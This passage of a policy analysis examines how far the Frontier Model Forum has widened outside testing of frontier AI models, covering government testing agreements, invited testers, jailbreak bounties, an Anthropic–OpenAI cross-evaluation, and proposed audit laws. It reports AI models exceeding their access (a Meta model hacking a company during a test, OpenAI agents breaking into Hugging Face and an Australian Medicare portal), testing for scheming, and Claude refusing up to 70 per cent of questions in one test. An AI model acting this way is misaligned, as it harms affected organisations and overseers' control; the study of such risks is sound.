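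Under these agreements the government picks the testers, but each company decides whether to have an agreement. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Experts from other government agencies may also take part.

Little of this work reaches the public. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, but that total doesn't show which models did badly or what their developers changed. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI mentions that CAISI and UK AISI prefer to keep some of their findings private. That makes sense for a result about nerve agents, but it means outsiders have to take the value of the testing largely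 on trust.

The published terms do not let CAISI block a release, and NIST describes one purpose of the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements". But the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's public release. The Future of Life Institute reports that the department used an export-control directive and cited national security, but does not connect the order to any test by CAISI.

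A government tester can also be independent of companies but still depend on politicians. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successors might reasonably hesitate to publish a result the White House would dislike.

The Forum's influence on these agreements is hard to find. It joined the American institute's research consortium as a founding member in February 2024, six months before the first testing agreements, and that contact may have helped. But each company signed its own agreement, and the 2026 agreements came after the White House shifted toward safety. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without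 guardrails.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave the company's reasons for signing in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. She argued that testing builds trust and helps the company stay ahead of criminal misuse. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer was also its director on the Forum's board in December 2025, so the Forum's discussions could easily have shaped the decision, but Crampton's quoted remarks don't mention the Forum.

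UK AISI also works by agreement with each company, and Microsoft announced its agreement in May. Companies have sometimes shown the institute more than the model itself. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI showed it prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of the models that do the monitoring. UK AISI also tested unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.7, provided by Anthropic, for hacking ability and for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. Anthropic lets evaluators publish their findings after reviewing and possibly redacting them. UK AISI has no known power to delay a release, and there is no public record of the Forum arranging its access.

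In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine frontier models before wider release. According to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026), an earlier draft had allowed a much longer review. The White House ruled out licensing, and companies may decline without penalty. The order gave the Treasury, NIST and two security agencies 60 days to design classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

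The administration had finished the tests by early August. Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026) reported that the administration had not explained how it would report the results or whether it would publish any. OpenAI had asked the administration to give the Commerce Department's AI specialists the central role in the testing, so at least one company tried to influence who did the testing.

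After a White House meeting that month, developers of closed models agreed to provide access 30 days before release, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *Белый дом договорился с IT-гигантами о проверках ИИ-моделей*. The scheme excludes models with published weights, which is awkward because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad result but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The reports of the meeting name the invited companies and do not mention the Forum.

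### Specialists invited by the companies

Most other outside testers work at a company's invitation. The Future of Life Institute collected what nine companies had disclosed by 3 June 2026 about outside testing of their leading models. The table shows its findings for the five American companies.

| Company and model | Outside testers named | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased versions; full written reasoning for the misalignment tests; length not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
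| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, individual experts | A version without safety training; at most two to three weeks | Results from before release need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off; at most two to three weeks | Google summarises the findings and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | A version without safety training; length not stated | Testers' freedom to publish not stated |
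| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Testers have gained some time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Even three weeks is only 15 business days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Extra days would give testers time to fix a bug in the test set-up and start again.

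Apollo Research tested three of the five models for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's intentions. It found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than the models it used for comparison. This doesn't show how safe those other models were.

OpenAI also listed METR as a tester of loss-of-control risks and of models' ability to do AI research, though not directly for GPT-5.5. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, before the Forum existed. The Forum therefore did not start the practice of letting specialists examine unreleased models, though it may have helped spread it.

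OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline. In its survey answers, it described CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it or commercial dependence on it. It did not say the same of Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular, although it reported no governance ties with them. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but testers may still want to please the company to win another contract.

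Meta named the most testers but disclosed the least about their independence. One of them, Scale AI, is hardly independent, since Meta bought 49 per cent of it in June 2025. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta's own scientists also tested Muse Spark before its release, using PropensityBench, a test developed by researchers at the university and Scale AI. A company can't easily tailor a test that others designed, but its staff still decide how to run it and what to report.

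Meta did better than OpenAI on timing. Its outside tests ended before most of its staff could use the model, while OpenAI's ended after broad internal use had begun. Testing that ends then can still protect customers, but it comes too late to protect the company's own systems, or anyone else's if an agent escapes during internal work.

Outside testers can cause accidents too. The attack by a Meta model that the company disclosed on 5 August 2026 happened during a test by Irregular, a security firm that had accidentally given the model internet access. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that Irregular called this the same problem Anthropic had disclosed the week before. When a few firms test models for several members, one mistake in a test set-up can affect all of those members. Irregular said it was writing a paper on best practices for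 containing models during such tests, which the Forum would have been well suited to write.

Companies also pay members of the public to attack their safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats its protections across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to get past GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Both companies require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. These programmes can find faults that a small team misses, but the company chooses what counts as a fault and can fix or ignore it in private.

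### Rivals and embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

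Competitors have the skill to find serious faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to look for them, but they may go easy if both expect to publish. In this case each company reported faults in the other's models, which counts against that suspicion. The exchange could not have stopped a release because the models were already on the market.

Two of the Forum's founders had carried out an exchange that a trade body could organise for all its members, but there is no public sign that the Forum arranged it or extended it to the others. The Forum may still have made the exchange easier, since staff from both companies already met in its working groups.

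On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with a permanent place in a company could follow a model through training and internal use, which visitors cannot do in three weeks.

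The value of the pledges depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether the evaluators can publish without permission, and what happens when they object to a release. A company could keep control of all three and still honour its pledge. Amodei and Altman made their promises only for their own companies. In the three years before that, the Forum had produced no such promise from its whole membership.

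### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is the best evidence that the Forum has widened outside testing, because it supports independent research, which can produce methods and testers that no single company controls. The Forum's founders announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million and said it would mainly support new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models. Besides the founders, the donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

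According to the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications, the first round of research grants came in April 2024, grant-making on AI and biology in June 2025, and the announcement of new grantees in December 2025. The list does not give the amount awarded in each round. The whole fund, about $12 million, would pay for 20 to 40 limited audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated. The fund is small for the companies involved but large for academic researchers, whose projects often need a few hundred thousand dollars.

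A research grant does not give its holder access to an unreleased model. A grantee might develop a better test that a company then runs itself, as Meta did with PropensityBench, which would spread the method without making the testing more independent. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on outside testers does not link any tester's work to a grant from the fund, though some grantees may still have tested members' models. The Forum could settle this by publishing, for each grant, whether the grantee had access to a model before release, which company gave it, and on what terms.

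There is better evidence for a project that the Forum co-funded and coordinated, though the institute doesn't say whether the money came from the fund. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. Some participants could use models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet.

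Such a trial can show whether a model helps novices do laboratory work, which written tests cannot. A model may describe a procedure perfectly and still be of little use to them, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. These trials are slow and expensive, and every developer benefits from the results whether or not it helped pay, so sharing the cost through a trade body is sensible. Google DeepMind included the trial's preliminary results in its risk assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

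In this case the Forum did act as a bridge, because outsiders tested a member's model in a study that the Forum had helped to fund and coordinate. But the benefit may not last. By June 2026, none of the nine companies in the index had reported a trial of this kind for its leading model. A trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes less informative about its successors as they improve, so the Forum would have to pay for new trials regularly.

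### What the Future of Life Institute found

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is the broadest public comparison of how companies handle safety. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mainly from published documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Seven academics and policy experts then graded the companies. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get an overall score.

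Two of the indicators directly concern outside testing. The first is whether outsiders tested the model before release. The second is whether independent experts checked the company's own safety evaluations, which is close to what the Forum calls confirmation. All nine companies have the entry "Not Mentioned" for the second indicator.

In August 2025, the Forum described several ways to do such a check. Ten months later, none of the four members in the index had reported one for its leading model. A company might have commissioned a review privately or for a different model, and the index credits Anthropic's safety framework with a commitment to outside review of its risk reports. Still, the finding suggests that members prefer to have outsiders run extra tests rather than check the company's own work. Extra tests can reveal a new danger, but checking the company's work can also reveal mistakes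 by its staff.

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little will get a low grade on the index, and one that writes long reports may get a higher grade than it deserves.

The institute also has its own views about how AI should develop. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A reader who opposes such a ban, or doubts that answering a survey makes anyone safer, has good reason to discount the overall scores. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the panel disagreed.

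The document is also inconsistent in places. It gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in a table and C+ in the text. It praises Meta's bug bounties in its summary for covering catastrophic risks, but in its evidence it describes a programme restricted to privacy and security problems. These problems suggest caution about small differences in score, but they don't undermine the evidence on outside testers, which comes largely from the companies' own statements and is more useful than the grades.

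### Members and non-members

The four Forum members in the index took the first four places. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Z.ai was the best non-member with 0.88, followed by Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine, so if membership had nothing to do with the ranking, the chance of members taking all four top places would be:

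1 ÷ 126 ≈ 0.8 per cent

The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show that membership improved anyone's conduct. The founders created the Forum partly because they already cared about these risks, or wanted the public to think so. Amazon and Meta chose to apply, and the Forum's criteria require members to have published safety guidelines. The index gives credit for some of the same things, so members would probably score well even if the Forum had done nothing after admitting them. The more careful firms may have joined, which would make the Forum look better than it is, whereas the worry in the chemical industry was adverse selection, with the worst firms joining to hide.

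Members and non-members are also hard to compare because they come from different countries. All four members in the index are American, while three of the five non-members are Chinese and one is French. The Chinese and French companies face different laws, and American and British testers may have less interest in them or less access. Among the five American companies, the only non-member, xAI, came last. If the order were random, that would happen one time in five, which is too often to draw any conclusion from it.

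Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have government testing agreements with CAISI. So does xAI, although the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no notice of xAI joining. The index's entry for xAI is blank partly because the index assessed Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025, about six months before xAI signed its agreement.

Meta, a member since 2024, was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal review as of 24 June, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the New York Times. The headline of a report published that day, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), suggests that an agreement was close. The Next Web still called Meta the last major holdout on 2 July. Meta was among the companies invited to the White House in August, but no known later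 report shows that it has signed with CAISI. Amazon, the sixth member, does not appear in NIST's announcement either.

Four of the six members therefore have known agreements with CAISI, as does the one American non-member in the index. With so few companies, one chief executive's decision could change the comparison. If Meta signed an agreement, the members' share would rise from 67 to 83 per cent, even if the Forum had played no part.

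Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Meta has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as have Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Four of the six are on the Forum's last published list of members. Microsoft and Amazon did not attend the meeting. White House pressure seems to explain who agreed at least as well as Forum membership does.

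Researchers usually deal with selection bias by comparing each company before and after it joined. This doesn't work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had let outsiders test their models before the Forum existed. Meta is a better case, since it joined ten months after the launch. It rose from sixth place in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index to fourth in summer 2026, but it had already been a member for well over a year by the winter index. The institute's reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to advanced AI risks after a leadership reshuffle, which fits the timing of the rise better than joining the Forum does.

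The differences among members show that the Forum has not brought them to a common standard. Anthropic named one outside tester for its leading model while Meta named eight, and Meta held out after four other members had signed with CAISI. The Forum could still have a weaker influence, but finding it would take internal records, such as minutes showing that a member had refused a tester, heard objections from the others and then changed its mind.

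## What the Forum has told governments and what governments have done

Members of the Frontier Model Forum seem to accept outside testing more because of government pressure than because they belong to the Forum. But the Forum may have affected that pressure, either by helping officials design good checks or by persuading them that none were needed. All six public submissions that the Forum had listed by the end of July 2026 went to US federal bodies rather than to the European Union, Britain or Australia. None concerned a state bill. Yet the EU and Illinois have both written outside checks into law. The Forum's staff may have spoken to those governments in private.

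### Support for voluntary testing

The Forum gave its clearest backing to outside testers in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan. The new administration had revoked its predecessor's main order on AI, and the future of the government's testing institute was uncertain. The Forum argued in its *FMF Response* (2025) that the government has unique expertise and intelligence on weapons, and that companies need its help to test for such dangers. It supported "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts", new test facilities at sites such as Sandia National Laboratories, and closer work with UK AISI.

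In a plan published in July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which is close to what the Forum had requested. But the White House had received more than 10,000 responses, and Anthropic and OpenAI had separately asked for much the same. The Forum's letter may have helped, but the outcome would probably have been similar without it.

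In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to treat general-purpose models separately in its planned testing standard. Engineers can specify tests for a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays because they know its inputs and how it can fail, but they cannot list in advance everything people might do with a general-purpose model. The Forum also recommended that NIST draw on the Forum's reports, including the one on third-party assessment, and then take the draft to the international committee that writes AI standards.

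The Forum also asked NIST to clarify whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, the formal process of checking a product against a standard. Auditors would need that part most. The Forum wanted clear guidelines if NIST included it, but did not urge NIST to include it.

A more promising route may be through INCITS, an American standards committee for information technology. In his June 2026 statement to the House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) pointed to the committee's project on a standard for managing the risks of frontier AI. If the standard is specific enough that a company could fail to meet it, it would give auditors the criteria that the Forum's own guidance lacks. Meserole said the Forum contributes to standards work but did not describe its part in this project.

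In two narrower comments, the Forum invited the government to do more. Its *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (December 2024) said that government safety institutes were well placed to help set norms for reporting chemical and biological tests, including to the public. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (March 2026) asked CAISI to develop rigorous, repeatable ways of evaluating AI agents. The Forum would probably not have made either suggestion if it wanted to keep officials away from its members' models.

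The comment on agents also put "rogue action" first among four security concerns, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Forum named prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, as a core driver of this risk. OpenAI's agents acted without an attacker's direction, so the warning only partly applied to that break-in.

### Requests for limits

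The Forum has reservations about how much companies should disclose and how they should measure danger. In 2024 NIST's draft voluntary guidance on preventing misuse, NIST 800-1, advised developers to describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them, and to share the results. The Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) agreed that experts need such openness to validate a company's work, but warned that "excessive transparency" could help attackers and could let test questions leak into the training data of later models. It suggested that developers might disclose some questions and hide the rest.

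That is a reasonable rule for publication, but the Forum did not propose letting an examiner bound by confidentiality see all the questions, which could be done without creating either problem.

The Forum also wanted NIST to say explicitly that developers should assess marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose that 10 per cent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with a search engine, 18 per cent with last year's models and 20 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 10 percentage points over the search engine but only 2 over last year's models. If every developer uses the second comparison, each release looks nearly harmless while the total danger keeps growing. In 2024 the Forum gave a search engine as its example of what to compare a model with, but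 a year later it described the comparison as "other available applications and resources, including non-AI tools", which allows either.

In June 2026, Meserole advised building on existing information-sharing channels instead of "standing up new institutions from scratch". This is the closest the Forum has come in public to advising the government against creating a new body. He was talking about warnings and threat reports, not inspectors, and in the same statement he praised CAISI's investment in testing. An opponent of a new regulator could still quote the line.

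### No position on compulsory checks

The Forum took no position in any of the six submissions on a legal duty to admit outside examiners. This is partly because of its policy against lobbying, which Meserole cited when he told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures.

The Forum probably does not lobby in the legal sense. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts testimony to congressional committees and written replies to public requests for comment, which appears to cover everything on the Forum's list. The Forum's first tax return covers the period up to June 2024, before the first of these submissions, so it does not show whether the Forum kept to its policy against lobbying afterwards. These exemptions would not cover private conversations with officials, but no evidence has emerged that the Forum has lobbied that way.

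The other reason is that the Forum comments where its members agree, and they have disagreed about regulation. When it wrote to NIST in September 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 was awaiting the governor's decision. The bill would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. The Forum could not have spoken for all four of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, because the first three opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded, after winning amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

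The Forum's silence reveals little about what its members want, because its rules would keep it from commenting on an audit law whether most members feared the law or welcomed it.

Members also address governments separately, sometimes at the same time as the Forum. Anthropic (2026) sent CAISI its own reply on agent security on the same day as the Forum. Members have gone well beyond the Forum on legislation. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint of their own.

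In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the independent audits that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work, and it has not endorsed the rest of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that others in the industry had pushed back against the audits in an earlier draft.

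### How the Forum's work could enter the law

There is only weak evidence that officials rely on the Forum. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, urged NIST to build the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations into its guidance on misuse. The request shows that the Forum's work had support outside the Forum, but one of the Alliance's two founders was a Forum member, and the request does not show that NIST agreed. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues at CAISI, analyses the comments on agent security. Officials evidently read what such groups send them, but that does not establish whose advice they took.

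Legislators have meanwhile left room for developers to rely on industry guidance. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". Neither phrase names an organisation, but a company that had to show it followed accepted practice could cite the Forum's reports, which the largest American developers helped write.

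The Forum's guidance could gain legal weight this way without any legislator having chosen it. That would help external verification if the guidance were demanding. At present, though, a company could cite the Forum's report on third-party assessment to show that giving testers a few days with a finished product is normal. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by having a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. ARI similarly accepts that developers should have a say in the standards but insists that the government write them.

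### What governments have required

Governments have adopted or proposed several outside checks that go further than the Forum's guidance. Some are much more binding than others.

| Measure | Audit or inspection | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of whether a developer follows its own framework | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
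| FRONTIER Act | Annual compliance audit for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the largest | Before a House committee in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Signatories hire an external auditor | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026, with auditors due by 31 December |
| Australian proposal | Developers must allow independent evaluation | Announced 10 November 2026; no draft law or start date |

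The EU's powers come closest to external inspection in the full sense. The Commission can demand documents from a company. If the documents do not show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The company does not choose who examines the model and cannot lawfully refuse the examination. The Commission can require access through a software interface or to the source code, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

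But the Commission does not have to examine any developer. Unlike chemical plants, which get routine visits, a developer may never see an EU examiner unless something has gone wrong. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Because the powers are so new, their value depends mostly on how often the Commission is willing to use them.

Illinois has chosen regular audits with a narrower purpose. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out that the auditors will assess only whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. A company with a vague framework could pass easily. The certifiers of Responsible Care had a similarly narrow job, and their work had no clear effect on members' conduct. The Forum could make the Illinois audits more useful by getting its members to make precise commitments in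 their frameworks.

The FRONTIER Act would address that weakness. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced its introduction on 23 July by members of both parties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out two levels of duty:

- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their framework. They would publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials.
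- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department. It would judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and it could see unredacted records at any time.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days at a time after a full one. A company that broke such an order could have to pay $10 million a day for each violation. The bill would also limit the government, by making these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. ARI claims that the administration already regularly prevents releases on criteria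 it has not specified.

Under the bill's unusual test of adequacy, safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with a real chance of causing a disaster might therefore pass if its expected benefits were large enough, and auditors have no established method for weighing the two. On marginal risk, however, the U.S. House of Representatives text is stricter than the Forum's advice. It excuses a model for giving out dangerous information only if people could find much the same information in a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer could compare its model with a search engine, but not with earlier AI models of that kind.

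The verifiers would have a right of access and a duty to report outside the company, but the company would still choose its own verifier from those licensed. To get a licence, an organisation would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. ARI thinks this arrangement would be inadequate at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. It wants government examiners to do the verification first. Later, each developer would have two verifiers, one it chose and one the government assigned, and all fees would pass through a public fund.

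The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and it targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress weakened the federal audits but kept this bar on state rules, the country could end up with less outside checking than Illinois already requires. In June Transformer doubted that an earlier draft would pass, since House Democrats had signalled strong opposition. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still pending in committee on 9 September.

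The White House accord will produce auditors sooner than any of these American laws if the signatories keep their word. It imposes no legal duty, so a company could miss the December deadline without penalty. The accord's value also depends on which standard the auditors apply and who reads their reports. A president who wanted to avoid legislation could cite the accord as proof that the companies were already under control. It would serve that purpose better than the Forum because it at least promises an audit.

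Australia's proposal grew out of OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government wants a new regulator, with significant penalties, to enforce the duties to allow independent evaluation and to report incidents rapidly. The government has not yet decided which companies the law would cover, what an evaluation would involve or how quickly a company must report. It accepted a recommendation from a review of the intrusion to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, a concern the Forum had raised in May.

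### Whether the Forum averted stronger laws

These measures show that the Forum has not been a complete substitute for external verification. The earliest test came in Europe in November 2023, four months after the Forum's launch, when France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, in place of binding rules, for the models underlying AI products. The proposal came from governments that wanted to protect European start-ups, and it failed. The following month, EU negotiators agreed on the binding duties that the Commission now enforces.

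Nobody can tell from these laws whether stronger or earlier ones would have passed without the Forum. Economists' theory of pre-emption predicts that a voluntary programme makes a law less likely, but not impossible. SB 1047 is the best candidate for a law that was averted. If California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed it, compulsory audits would have begun two years before those in Illinois. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not require audits.

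In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He mentioned the guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, but not the Forum. The Forum had supported that guidance, so it might have contributed very indirectly to the sense that work was under way. The companies' direct opposition is a far more likely influence, since they have the resources to make their case without a small trade body. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, eight times the Forum's total revenue in its 2025 financial year.

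Newsom did not cite the Forum as a reason to hold back, and Lehane argued for audits. ARI, which objects to self-regulation because developers can revise their commitments at will, does not mention the Forum in its blueprint. But these are only a few of the many statements about AI laws, and company lobbyists may have used the Forum in private meetings without leaving a public record.

Australia is the hardest test of the charge, because the industry already had a voluntary arrangement covering what went wrong there. The Forum's members had been sharing information with each other for more than a year when OpenAI delayed telling Services Australia about the intrusion. The government could have asked them to share it with the authorities too, which the Forum was already exploring. Instead, seven weeks after the prime minister disclosed the breach, the government announced that it would make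 notification compulsory.

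## The separate standards body that three members are planning

While legislators were drafting mandatory checks, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three founders of the Frontier Model Forum, began planning another industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Forum already had a mandate to work on standards, so the three companies could have asked it to write rules for outside testing or to accredit auditors. Their decision to plan a separate body is evidence that they thought the Forum could not do this work.

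### How the plan lost its supervisor

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) recommends a "frontier AI regulatory organization", a private body that companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Every company that has developed a frontier model would become a member. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. The body would set binding rules for its members, and the agency could veto those rules. The Forum's guidelines would be one source of the rules, alongside national and international standards.

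Google wanted to start with modest audits. Once a year, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, using documents agreed in advance, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models. The company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, which would go confidentially to the new body. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as voluntary. Auditors who see only documents chosen in advance cannot follow up a suspicion, so these audits would probably give less assurance than the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Google wanted deeper audits later, once there were standards to audit against.

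Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a bolder version on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AI with all of a human's cognitive abilities was probably only a few years away. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. It would test models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Submitting a model would be voluntary at first, but once the tests were shown to work, no frontier model could enter the American market without passing them. Most of the board would be independent, and the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

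Reports differ on how early testers would get the models. Axios reports that companies would share them up to 30 days before release, while *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports at least 30 days. Under Axios's wording, a company could share its model just one day before release.

The heads of the other two companies also wanted outside testing, but under different authorities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three men based their proposals on institutions other than the Forum.

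For a few weeks the federal version seemed likely. Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The plan then stalled. 李 attributes this, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts may be right, since public criticism can strengthen the position of officials who already have doubts.

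There was probably a legal obstacle as well. The SEC supervises self-regulators under securities law, which does not cover AI developers. A president could encourage companies to join a new body, but making them join would probably take an act of Congress.

According to 李, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. On this account, the companies had wanted oversight but did not get it. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan, who may have had reasons to present it that way, but Google's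 and Hassabis's published proposals support it.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would have four main tasks, according to 李:

- It would support third-party testing of models before release, including by setting standards for the tests.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
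- It would accredit audit firms and individual auditors.

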